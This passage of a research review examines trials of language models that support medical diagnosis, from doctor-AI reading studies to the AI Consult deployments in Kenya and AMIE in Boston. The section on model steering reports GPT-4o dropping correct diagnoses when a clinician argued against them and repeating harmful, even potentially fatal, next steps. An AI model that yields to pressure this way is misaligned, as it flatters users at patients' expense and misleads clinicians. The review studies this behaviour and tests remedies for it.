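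After doctors in the doctor-first group revised their answers, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. GPT-4 alone scored 87 to 90 per cent, depending on the summary used, which was only slightly higher than the doctors' revised score.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their design, because the model's own score had barely changed. That is plausible, but their participants also had more practice. About 39 per cent used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 per cent who used ChatGPT that often in the earlier trial. No group in the new trial used plain GPT-4, so the results don't separate the effect of the design from that of experience.

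### How the doctor's opinion changes the model's

Another drawback of having the doctor go first is that the doctor's diagnoses can influence GPT-4's. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, and checked whether it did so in a sample of 58 cases. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of cases when it had received them, and in 3 per cent when it had not.

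Lopez and colleagues measured this content steering on 61 journal cases with 21 versions of eight models. The average loss after a misleading differential was 5.4 points, but losses varied widely between models. GPT-4o's list included the correct disease 29.8 percentage points less often, while the result for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting did not change.

The simulated clinician also argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct disease, it changed its answer every time. When GPT-4o was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong disease, it changed its answer 97 per cent of the time. A doctor who wins an argument with GPT-4o therefore learns almost nothing about who was right. Versions of GPT-5 with reasoning on changed their answer in about 27 per cent of cases when the clinician was right and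 6 or 7 per cent when the clinician was wrong. Winning an argument with these versions is evidence that the doctor is right, because it is about four times as likely when the doctor is right as when the doctor is wrong. However, they also kept their wrong answer after most valid corrections.

The misleading clinicians in the simulation also proposed harmful next steps, and the models often repeated them. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the suggestions that expert raters thought could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11 per cent.

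One simple remedy was to add a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Another remedy was to run the model 20 times on each case and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that were repeated from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent, while keeping 73.1 per cent of the helpful suggestions from expert clinicians.

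Doctors can avoid the problem altogether by asking for the model's opinion before giving their own. That order did not lower doctors' scores in Everett and colleagues' trial, but the model they used was usually right. Seeing a weaker model's answer first could do more harm.

### Who gains, and from which model

A trial in Pakistan found the largest benefit for qualified doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors, all trained in AI, including the use of language models. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 per cent on up to six vignettes, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, cites specialist shortages and heavy patient loads as context for the result.

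The trial is often relevant to arguments for training, but it did not test the effect of training because both groups had received it. Another likely reason for the large gain is that the doctors had more room to improve. Without the model, they scored far below the American doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues, although the two trials may have used different cases and graders.

The prospective part of *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar effect of experience among doctors at one hospital. Twenty-eight doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, diagnosed five patients each with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They answered once alone, again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. Recently trained doctors and specialists from other fields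 improved significantly, while haematologists, who had done better alone, did not. After the ten suggestions, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The study had no control group that revised its answers without the model, so some of the improvement may again come from reconsidering the case.

Medical students gained even more in rheumatology. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a model listed the correct disease first in 77.5 per cent of their answers, compared with 32.4 per cent for students without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of students with the model were right, and none of the students without it were.

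Doctors did not diagnose rheumatic disease more accurately with Prof. Valmed, a language model system whose European CE mark allows its sale for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the ALLIANCE trial randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three published cases with Prof. Valmed or with their usual resources. The correct disease came first in 33.3 per cent of answers with the product and 35.0 per cent without it. Doctors using it took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

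Both groups improved on their first, unaided answers. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the starting accuracy as 22.2 per cent for the Prof. Valmed group and 23.3 per cent for the other group. The product was thus about as useful as an ordinary search and more than twice as fast. Saving nearly two minutes per case could matter in a busy clinic, unless doctors spend that time checking wrong answers.

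On its own, Prof. Valmed also put the correct disease first in 33.3 per cent of attempts, so doctors who copied its answers exactly would have done no better than the control group. With only three cases, that figure is weak evidence of the product's general ability, since a model that always solved one case and always failed the other two would score the same.

The trials used different cases and measures, so the scores below can be compared only within a row. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how far doctors using the model closed the gap between doctors with ordinary resources and the model alone.

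| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, first ten | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
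| ALLIANCE, first choice | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | no lead |

The two trials with almost no benefit had different problems. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored far higher than the doctors, but using it helped them little. In ALLIANCE, the product was no more accurate than the doctors' usual resources, so copying its answers would not have helped them.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or the facts contradict it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which researchers in Pakistan measured this tendency in 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. The doctors had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult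 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

The errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant but still detectable by a trained doctor, according to the registry record reproduced by MedPath. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

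| | Advice unchanged | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the average loss on the other three was twice as large, or about 28 points on the reasoning score.

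Not all of that loss is automation bias, because the doctors given flawed recommendations also went without the correct ones that the other group received. In the earlier Pakistani trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points, so losing good advice might alone account for a similar drop. A third group with no model would have separated the two effects. This trial does show that training did not enable the doctors to make up for wrong advice, even when they were free to ignore it, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course reduced the damage.

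Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice, at least in reading mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Readers at every level rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong the figure fell to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and this experiment too compared wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice.

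The study of rare blood diseases is weaker evidence that bad advice misleads doctors. Doctors were much less likely to improve their answers when o1's ten suggestions omitted the correct disease. But the analysis combined answers that got worse with answers that stayed the same, and doctors are unlikely to learn the right disease from a list that omits it. The odds ratio was 46, with an interval from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Showing doctors the model's reasoning did not help them when the list omitted the correct disease.

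A warning beside the advice may help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases, this time in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the 72 doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

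The trial presented the two cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The case rating is more likely to have helped because it differed between sound and flawed recommendations. It may work less well on errors a model makes on its own, because several models can make the same mistake but may more easily detect one that a person inserted.

### The average effect

Tretow and colleagues pooled 101 results from 42 studies that compared doctors working with and without a language model. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) gives the average effect on diagnostic accuracy as a Hedges' g of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. Goh and colleagues assumed a spread of 16.2 points when planning their trial, which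 would make 0.22 a gain of about 3.6 points.

The benefit varied widely between medical fields and models, although the summary doesn't give a figure for how much. The narrow confidence interval shows only how precisely the analysis estimated the average. A hospital with a different model and different doctors could see a much larger benefit, or none. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations, so the average is also a poor guide to the effect on patients.

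### Why the gains are often small

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, all 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, but some may have read a correct suggestion and rejected it. McDuff and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their interface suggested that doctors ask the model for its ten most likely diagnoses, yet the doctors' revised lists contained the correct disease less often than the model's own lists.

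In ALLIANCE, by contrast, a comparison of doctors' answers before and after they used Prof. Valmed showed substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Doctors in the Prof. Valmed group also became more overconfident, as their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 per cent while their accuracy rose from 22 to 33 per cent. The control group was overconfident too. These analyses were exploratory and concern a model that was usually wrong, but other trials could easily repeat them, since they need only the doctor's first answer, the model's answer and the doctor's final answer.

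Only Everett and colleagues' trial tested anchoring by randomising whether doctors saw the model's opinion before or after giving their own. Seeing the model's opinion first did not reduce accuracy, and doctors who did so were more accurate on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors in the other group may have stuck to their first answers, or received less independent advice because the model had seen those answers. Lopez and colleagues' experiments confirm that models can be influenced in this way, but no real doctors took part, so the experiments do not show how much this influence reduces a doctor's accuracy.

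There is little direct evidence for the popular explanation that doctors prompt the model poorly. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who used the model more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, while less frequent users lost half a point. The interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16, so this difference could easily be chance. Later trials with better results gave doctors ready-made instructions or prior training, but they also involved other doctors or other models. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give the same model to doctors with and without training, or with and without a built-in prompt.

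The evidence on long answers is also thin. A radiology trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several formats of advice. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with a plain answer and by 2.5 with a differential diagnosis, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the study of rare blood diseases, adding the model's reasoning to its ten suggestions had no clear effect. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial improved even though the model gave them five diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the three of each they had to provide. None of these trials varied only the length of an answer.

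The cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues left room for improvement, since unaided doctors missed about a quarter of the points and GPT-4's score showed that most of these could be earned. But the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned for 200 to 250 completed cases, which would give them a good chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. Detecting the average gain of 3.6 points would have taken about five times as many cases, or 1,000 to 1,200, because the number required grows with the square of the precision needed.

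When a trial uses only three or six different cases, a model's result may depend heavily on which ones the researchers choose, and adding more doctors would not solve this. Most of the trials also gave doctors a finished written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested a voice-based model that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. Suggestions at that stage can change which questions the doctor asks, an effect that trials with written cases cannot measure.

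## Use in live care

In a real visit, unlike a trial with written cases, the clinician decides what to write down, may be too busy to read an alert, and may already have explained the treatment when the alert appears. The patient's recovery also depends on taking the medicine and coming back if it fails. Only studies of real visits can measure these factors. The largest such study took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi.

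### How AI Consult interrupts a visit

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work in the background each time they leave an important field, such as the complaint, the diagnosis or the prescriptions. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a green tick needs no action, a yellow bell can be opened or ignored, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

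Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about missing details in the history, so Penda raised the threshold for them. When many clinicians used the tool at once, the responses came too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

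### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians with the tool and 18,990 to those without it. The paper's headline total of 39,849 is slightly higher than the sum of these groups. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the last seven weeks, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

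| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. If the graders were right, that is a large benefit for a tool that runs in the background.

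However, the graders saw only what the clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote more. By the end of the study, their typical note had 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where this effect would be strongest. When two doctors graded the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.23). As in the emergency department experiment, such disagreement is more likely to have hidden a real difference than to have created a false one.

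OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. Penda developed the tool and employed the clinicians. Random assignment and blinded grading limit the influence of these interests, but they don't correct for any preference the graders had for longer notes.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 61 per cent did not respond. Of those who did, 3.8 per cent in the AI Consult group and 4.3 per cent in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Patients who the graders thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent, against 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had been given what they wanted.

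### Whether patients recovered

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, used patients' health as its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

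Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the result's direction, probably because the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9 per cent of those in the other group.

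The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. The result makes such a large benefit unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. They estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

A trial of this size can also miss rare but important successes, because a few of them among thousands of colds and stomach complaints would hardly change the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a heart murmur in an infant that she says she would have missed on any other day. She credits AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Nobody can know whether she would have found it without the tool.

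Six Kenyan family doctors also graded the notes from 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, announced this as an improvement in clinical decision-making. That may be true, but the evidence again comes from written records. More specific checks on antibiotics, malaria drugs, high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition showed no clear improvement.

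The trial may have underestimated the tool's potential. It started four days after the first study ended, in the same clinics, so some clinicians in its control group may already have learned from the alerts. It also gave clinicians no extra incentive to follow the alerts. In the first study, diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4 per cent in the month before Penda began coaching clinicians to respond to them, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

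An independent safety board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and at scheduled points after that. It could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial if safety concerns arose, but the trial had no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

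### Ignored alerts and unfinished care

During the first study, AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access and logged the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so the alerts were having very little effect. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20 per cent among those with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

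Diagnostic errors were more common when the last diagnosis check was red or yellow than when it was green. The graders found an error in 46 per cent of visits where the check was red, 35 per cent where it was yellow and still 21 per cent where it was green.

In the later trial, the family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20 per cent fully and 57 per cent partly, and did not follow the other 23 per cent. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in 28 per cent of cases.

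The reviewers' harsh verdict may be partly unfair, because a clinician can have a good reason that the reviewer does not see. One of Penda's clinicians complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But if the reviewers were mostly right, clinicians lost much of the benefit of sound advice.

Live studies can also follow patients after a correct diagnosis, which a test of diagnostic accuracy would count as a success whether or not treatment followed. In the trial, 23 of the 132 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure in the AI Consult group started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 in the control group. Some of the untreated patients may have needed a second blood pressure reading first.

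The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it in the first study, but 11 minutes in both groups in the trial. Clinicians spent the extra time mostly on visits with many alerts, so the difference may have shrunk in the trial because nobody was coaching them to respond to alerts.

### Grading by doctors who examined the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether graders who see only notes agree with doctors who have met the patient. The study enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient first, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided all the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The doctor later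 rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41 per cent of cases and the prescriptions in 54 per cent. In 95 per cent of cases, they said the feedback helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The feedback had no effect on missing diagnoses. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, and there was weak evidence that the feedback prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

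Three doctors with more training, who had not met the patients, then reviewed the notes of 59 of them. Two of the three reviewed each patient's notes. The table shows how the share of plans with each problem changed after the model's feedback.

| Problem with the plan | Reviewers who saw only the notes | Doctors who had examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
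| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

All three changes were statistically significant for the reviewers who saw only notes, but none was significant for the doctors at the clinic. The researchers picked these 59 patients because their original plans looked harmful or because the feedback had changed the rating, so the figures do not describe patients in general. With so few patients, the gap between the two groups of doctors could also be partly due to chance.

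Many of the disagreements concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The reviewers may have better understood the long-term risks, or the clinic's doctors may have known better whether a particular patient would keep to the treatment. Either way, the result is good reason for caution about the improvements at Penda, which were measured by the same kind of grading.

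As a more objective measure, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. Based on the published rates, the model's feedback led health workers to add about 38 tests for urinary infection and anaemia, which would have found about two more cases. It also led them to drop about 23 malaria tests and miss roughly one case. The clinic's doctors also missed most of the urinary infections and anaemia, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard.

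The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third. They chose recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Human review therefore did little to filter the advice in this study. More experienced clinicians might do better, since these health workers would normally have referred 77 per cent of the patients to a doctor.

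### A conversation before the appointment

A model can also question the patient before the doctor does. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested this with Google's AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Patients with an urgent appointment typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the doctor received the conversation and a summary.

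The practice had 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study. Among the patients with these visits, 114 began a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 also attended the appointment. Participants had to have a computer and speak English as their main language. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Participants were younger than the practice's usual patients.

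A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of immediate harm, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No conversation met these criteria. The team also paused after the first ten patients to review the supervision.

Supervisors stepped in with a comment three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. Although they stopped none of the 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be around 3 per cent. The supervisors also corrected errors with each patient afterwards, so the study gives little indication of how safe AMIE would be unsupervised.

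Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90 per cent of cases. It was among the first three suggestions in 75 per cent and first in 56 per cent. This is a strong result from a typed conversation, without an examination or tests. But for 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. It often rested on the judgement of a doctor who had been sent AMIE's list, which could have made the doctor more likely to agree with AMIE.

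Blinded graders rated AMIE's differentials about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE's differentials tended to be longer, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length to hide which was which. The graders therefore could not penalise AMIE for padding, although some supervisors raised concerns about broad lists in complex cases.

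Doctors returned 60 surveys about the appointments. In 16, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In 57 per cent of the other 44, they said the material had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether those changes improved the diagnosis or saved time. Google researchers helped to run the study and analyse the results.

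### Assistants inside the hospital record

Doctors who have a general assistant may rarely use it for diagnosis. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. It runs the open model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server and opens inside the electronic record. With each question, it receives dated entries for the patient's chronic conditions, medicines and allergies, along with recent notes and letters. Labelling known conditions this way might reduce how often the assistant repeats them unnecessarily, but the study did not test that.

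In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. More than 70 per cent of use was for summarising, finding information and drafting notes. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months. They averaged about three conversations per user per month, compared with 17 in the pilot, although some users may have joined late. Staff still used it mostly to find information and write.

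Griot and colleagues wanted to find out whether staff would adopt the assistant, so they deliberately did not measure patients' outcomes or time saved. Their figures show that a hospital can run such an assistant at scale, but not that it improves diagnosis. A summary that leaves out an old scan result can still affect a diagnosis. Staff gave less feedback once the assistant became routine, so a fall in complaints would be poor evidence that it was making fewer mistakes.

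The Brussels server cost about $400,000, and many hospitals would prefer something smaller. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), researchers at Lausanne University Hospital tested six small open models on stored, de-identified French records. Reporting on the paper that December in *Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial*, Yesil (2026) wrote that small models running on local hardware had failed at complex clinical work. Despite that title, the study was not a trial in live care, and no clinician used the answers to treat anyone.

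The models did well at finding two planted sentences about a purple dinosaur in a discharge letter, with a best F1 score of 99.8 per cent. That is probably much easier than noticing one relevant laboratory value among many. Clinicians' ratings of the models' suggested diagnoses and treatment plans generally ranged from dissatisfied to neutral. The models had no examples, search tools or extra training for the task, and several were already old. The test is a good reason not to use these particular models for diagnosis, but it did not measure what happens to patients when a hospital uses them.

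### Reports of harm

None of these studies documents a patient injured because a clinician followed a model's wrong diagnosis. During the first AI Consult study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven about patients in the AI Consult group and five about the others. According to Korom and colleagues, the tool's advice did not cause harm in any of these cases.

Two of the patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have access to the tool. The tool was running silently and had logged several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not display reliably in those early weeks, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.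 In three other cases, the tool failed to prevent a mistake. One of these was a misdiagnosis involving a peptic ulcer in a child.

Twelve reports are a poor measure of how often care goes wrong. At the error rates the graders found, there would have been thousands of diagnostic errors over the same period, most of which probably did no lasting harm or went unnoticed. In the later trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and six died, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

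The clearest evidence of near misses comes from an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when clinicians requested it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 per cent). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. The records do not show whether any of these patients were harmed. In 118 other cases, a risk present in the clinician's first version of the notes was absent from the final version.

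Clinicians changed their notes in only 38 per cent of visits, yet 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, so clinicians may have accepted harmful advice more readily than advice in general. Penda's own audit of 100 random cases from the same early version had found no unsafe responses. If 7.8 per cent of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include no harmful ones only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

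## What the evidence implies for deployment

Direct evidence supports some safeguards for diagnostic models, while others are reasonable responses to the faults reviewers found but have not been tested. Hospitals need to know which are which, because an untested safeguard may do nothing or may remove right answers along with wrong ones.

### What the answer should contain

The hypothetical breathless man's doctor received twenty diagnoses that included his old ones and omitted Fabry disease. A more useful answer might look like this (the gaps in his record are invented):

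| Part of the answer | Entry | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis | Fabry disease | GLA variant, corneal deposits, burning pain since boyhood, thickened heart wall; no enzyme test on file |
| New hypothesis | Narrowed heart arteries | Breathless on stairs, high blood pressure; no exercise test on file |
| Cannot-miss diagnosis | Pulmonary embolism | Nothing in the record rules it out |
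| Known disease, possibly worse | Chronic kidney disease | Could cause anaemia; last blood count eight months old |
| Not available to the model | Heart scan images, family history | Only the written scan report was on file |

The kidney disease still appears, but under its own heading and with a reason to look at it again. Hiding old diagnoses from the model would be simpler but would also remove clues, such as the lupus that explained another patient's inflamed heart.

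A list of possible diagnoses ranked only by likelihood could leave out pulmonary embolism, so one or two places should be reserved for diseases that are dangerous to miss. A disease should lose its reserved place once a test has ruled it out.

The last row shows the doctor what information the model could not have used. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that software show missing or unexpected input data. It also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

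| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate known diagnoses from new hypotheses | Inference | Giving current symptoms more weight helped one older system slightly, but no study has tested the layout |
| Tie each hypothesis to evidence in the record | Inference | In one study, showing doctors a model's reasoning had no clear effect |
| Limit the list to about five entries | Partly tested | Later entries were rarely right in one older system, but no trial has varied length alone |
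| Reserve a place for cannot-miss diagnoses | Inference | Follows from the harm of missing them |
| Show what the model did not receive | Inference | The FDA recommends it, but no trial has measured its effect |
| Get the model's opinion before giving it the doctor's | Tested | Misleading opinions made most models less accurate, and this order did not lower doctors' scores in a trial |
| Mark doubtful answers | Tested once | Doctors scored 7.6 points higher with warnings, in a trial with planted errors |

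### A separate route for genetic cases

In genetic cases, specialists should code the patient's phenotypes, and established software should filter and rank the variants before a language model receives them. Tests on solved cases support both this step and giving the model a description of each candidate disease. The laboratory should keep the software's ranking as well as the model's.

A geneticist should then confirm the variant's classification and whether it fits the patient, because models misread carriers, uncertain variants and negative tests even when their explanations sounded convincing. The Boston team reviewed every candidate this way, but no study has compared results with and without the review, so this requirement is an inference.

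On an ordinary ward without such data, the language model could do the smaller job of flagging records that contain both a genetic result and unexplained problems in several organs, and suggesting a referral. Nobody has tested this either, but a mistaken suggestion would waste a geneticist's time rather than put a wrong diagnosis in the record.

### Facts that never reach the model

A long record may not fit into a single request to a model, and sending all of it would be slow and expensive. Many tools therefore search the record first and give the model only the passages that match, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that this search will limit clinical tools more than invented facts will.

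Suppose a tool searches the breathless man's record for passages about breathlessness. It finds the clinic notes and the heart scan but misses the eye clinic's letter, which doesn't mention his breathing. The model then writes a list of possible diagnoses that omits Fabry disease. Every statement in it is true and links to the right note, so a doctor who follows all the links finds nothing wrong.

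Links to sources help doctors catch invented facts more than missing ones, because a doctor can open the source and see that it does not support the claim, although many don't. To check fully for missing facts, a doctor has to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. In an ongoing study, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

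Roberts and colleagues also expect search to improve more slowly than language models. Many systems still rely on BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. In 2020, a basic system with a 1960s design won the first round of a contest for searching COVID-19 research. Newer methods were clearly better by the third round, once their developers had data to tune them.

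This is a forecast, and there appears to be no large study of the harm that omissions cause. Models that can read more text at once should reduce the problem, but records are growing too, and the tests on hospital records showed that a model can read more text without using it well. Retrieval is therefore likely to matter most for patients with long histories, and hardly at all at triage, where the whole record may be half a page.

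A hospital can measure how many relevant facts its own tool loses in the record search and how many in the model. For a sample of patients, a doctor reads the full record and lists each fact that bears on the complaint. Reviewers then count how many of those facts the search found and how many the model used. In a hypothetical example, the doctor lists 400 facts, the search finds 340, and the model uses 289 of those. The search missed 60 facts, which a better model would not recover, and the model left out 51 of the facts it received.

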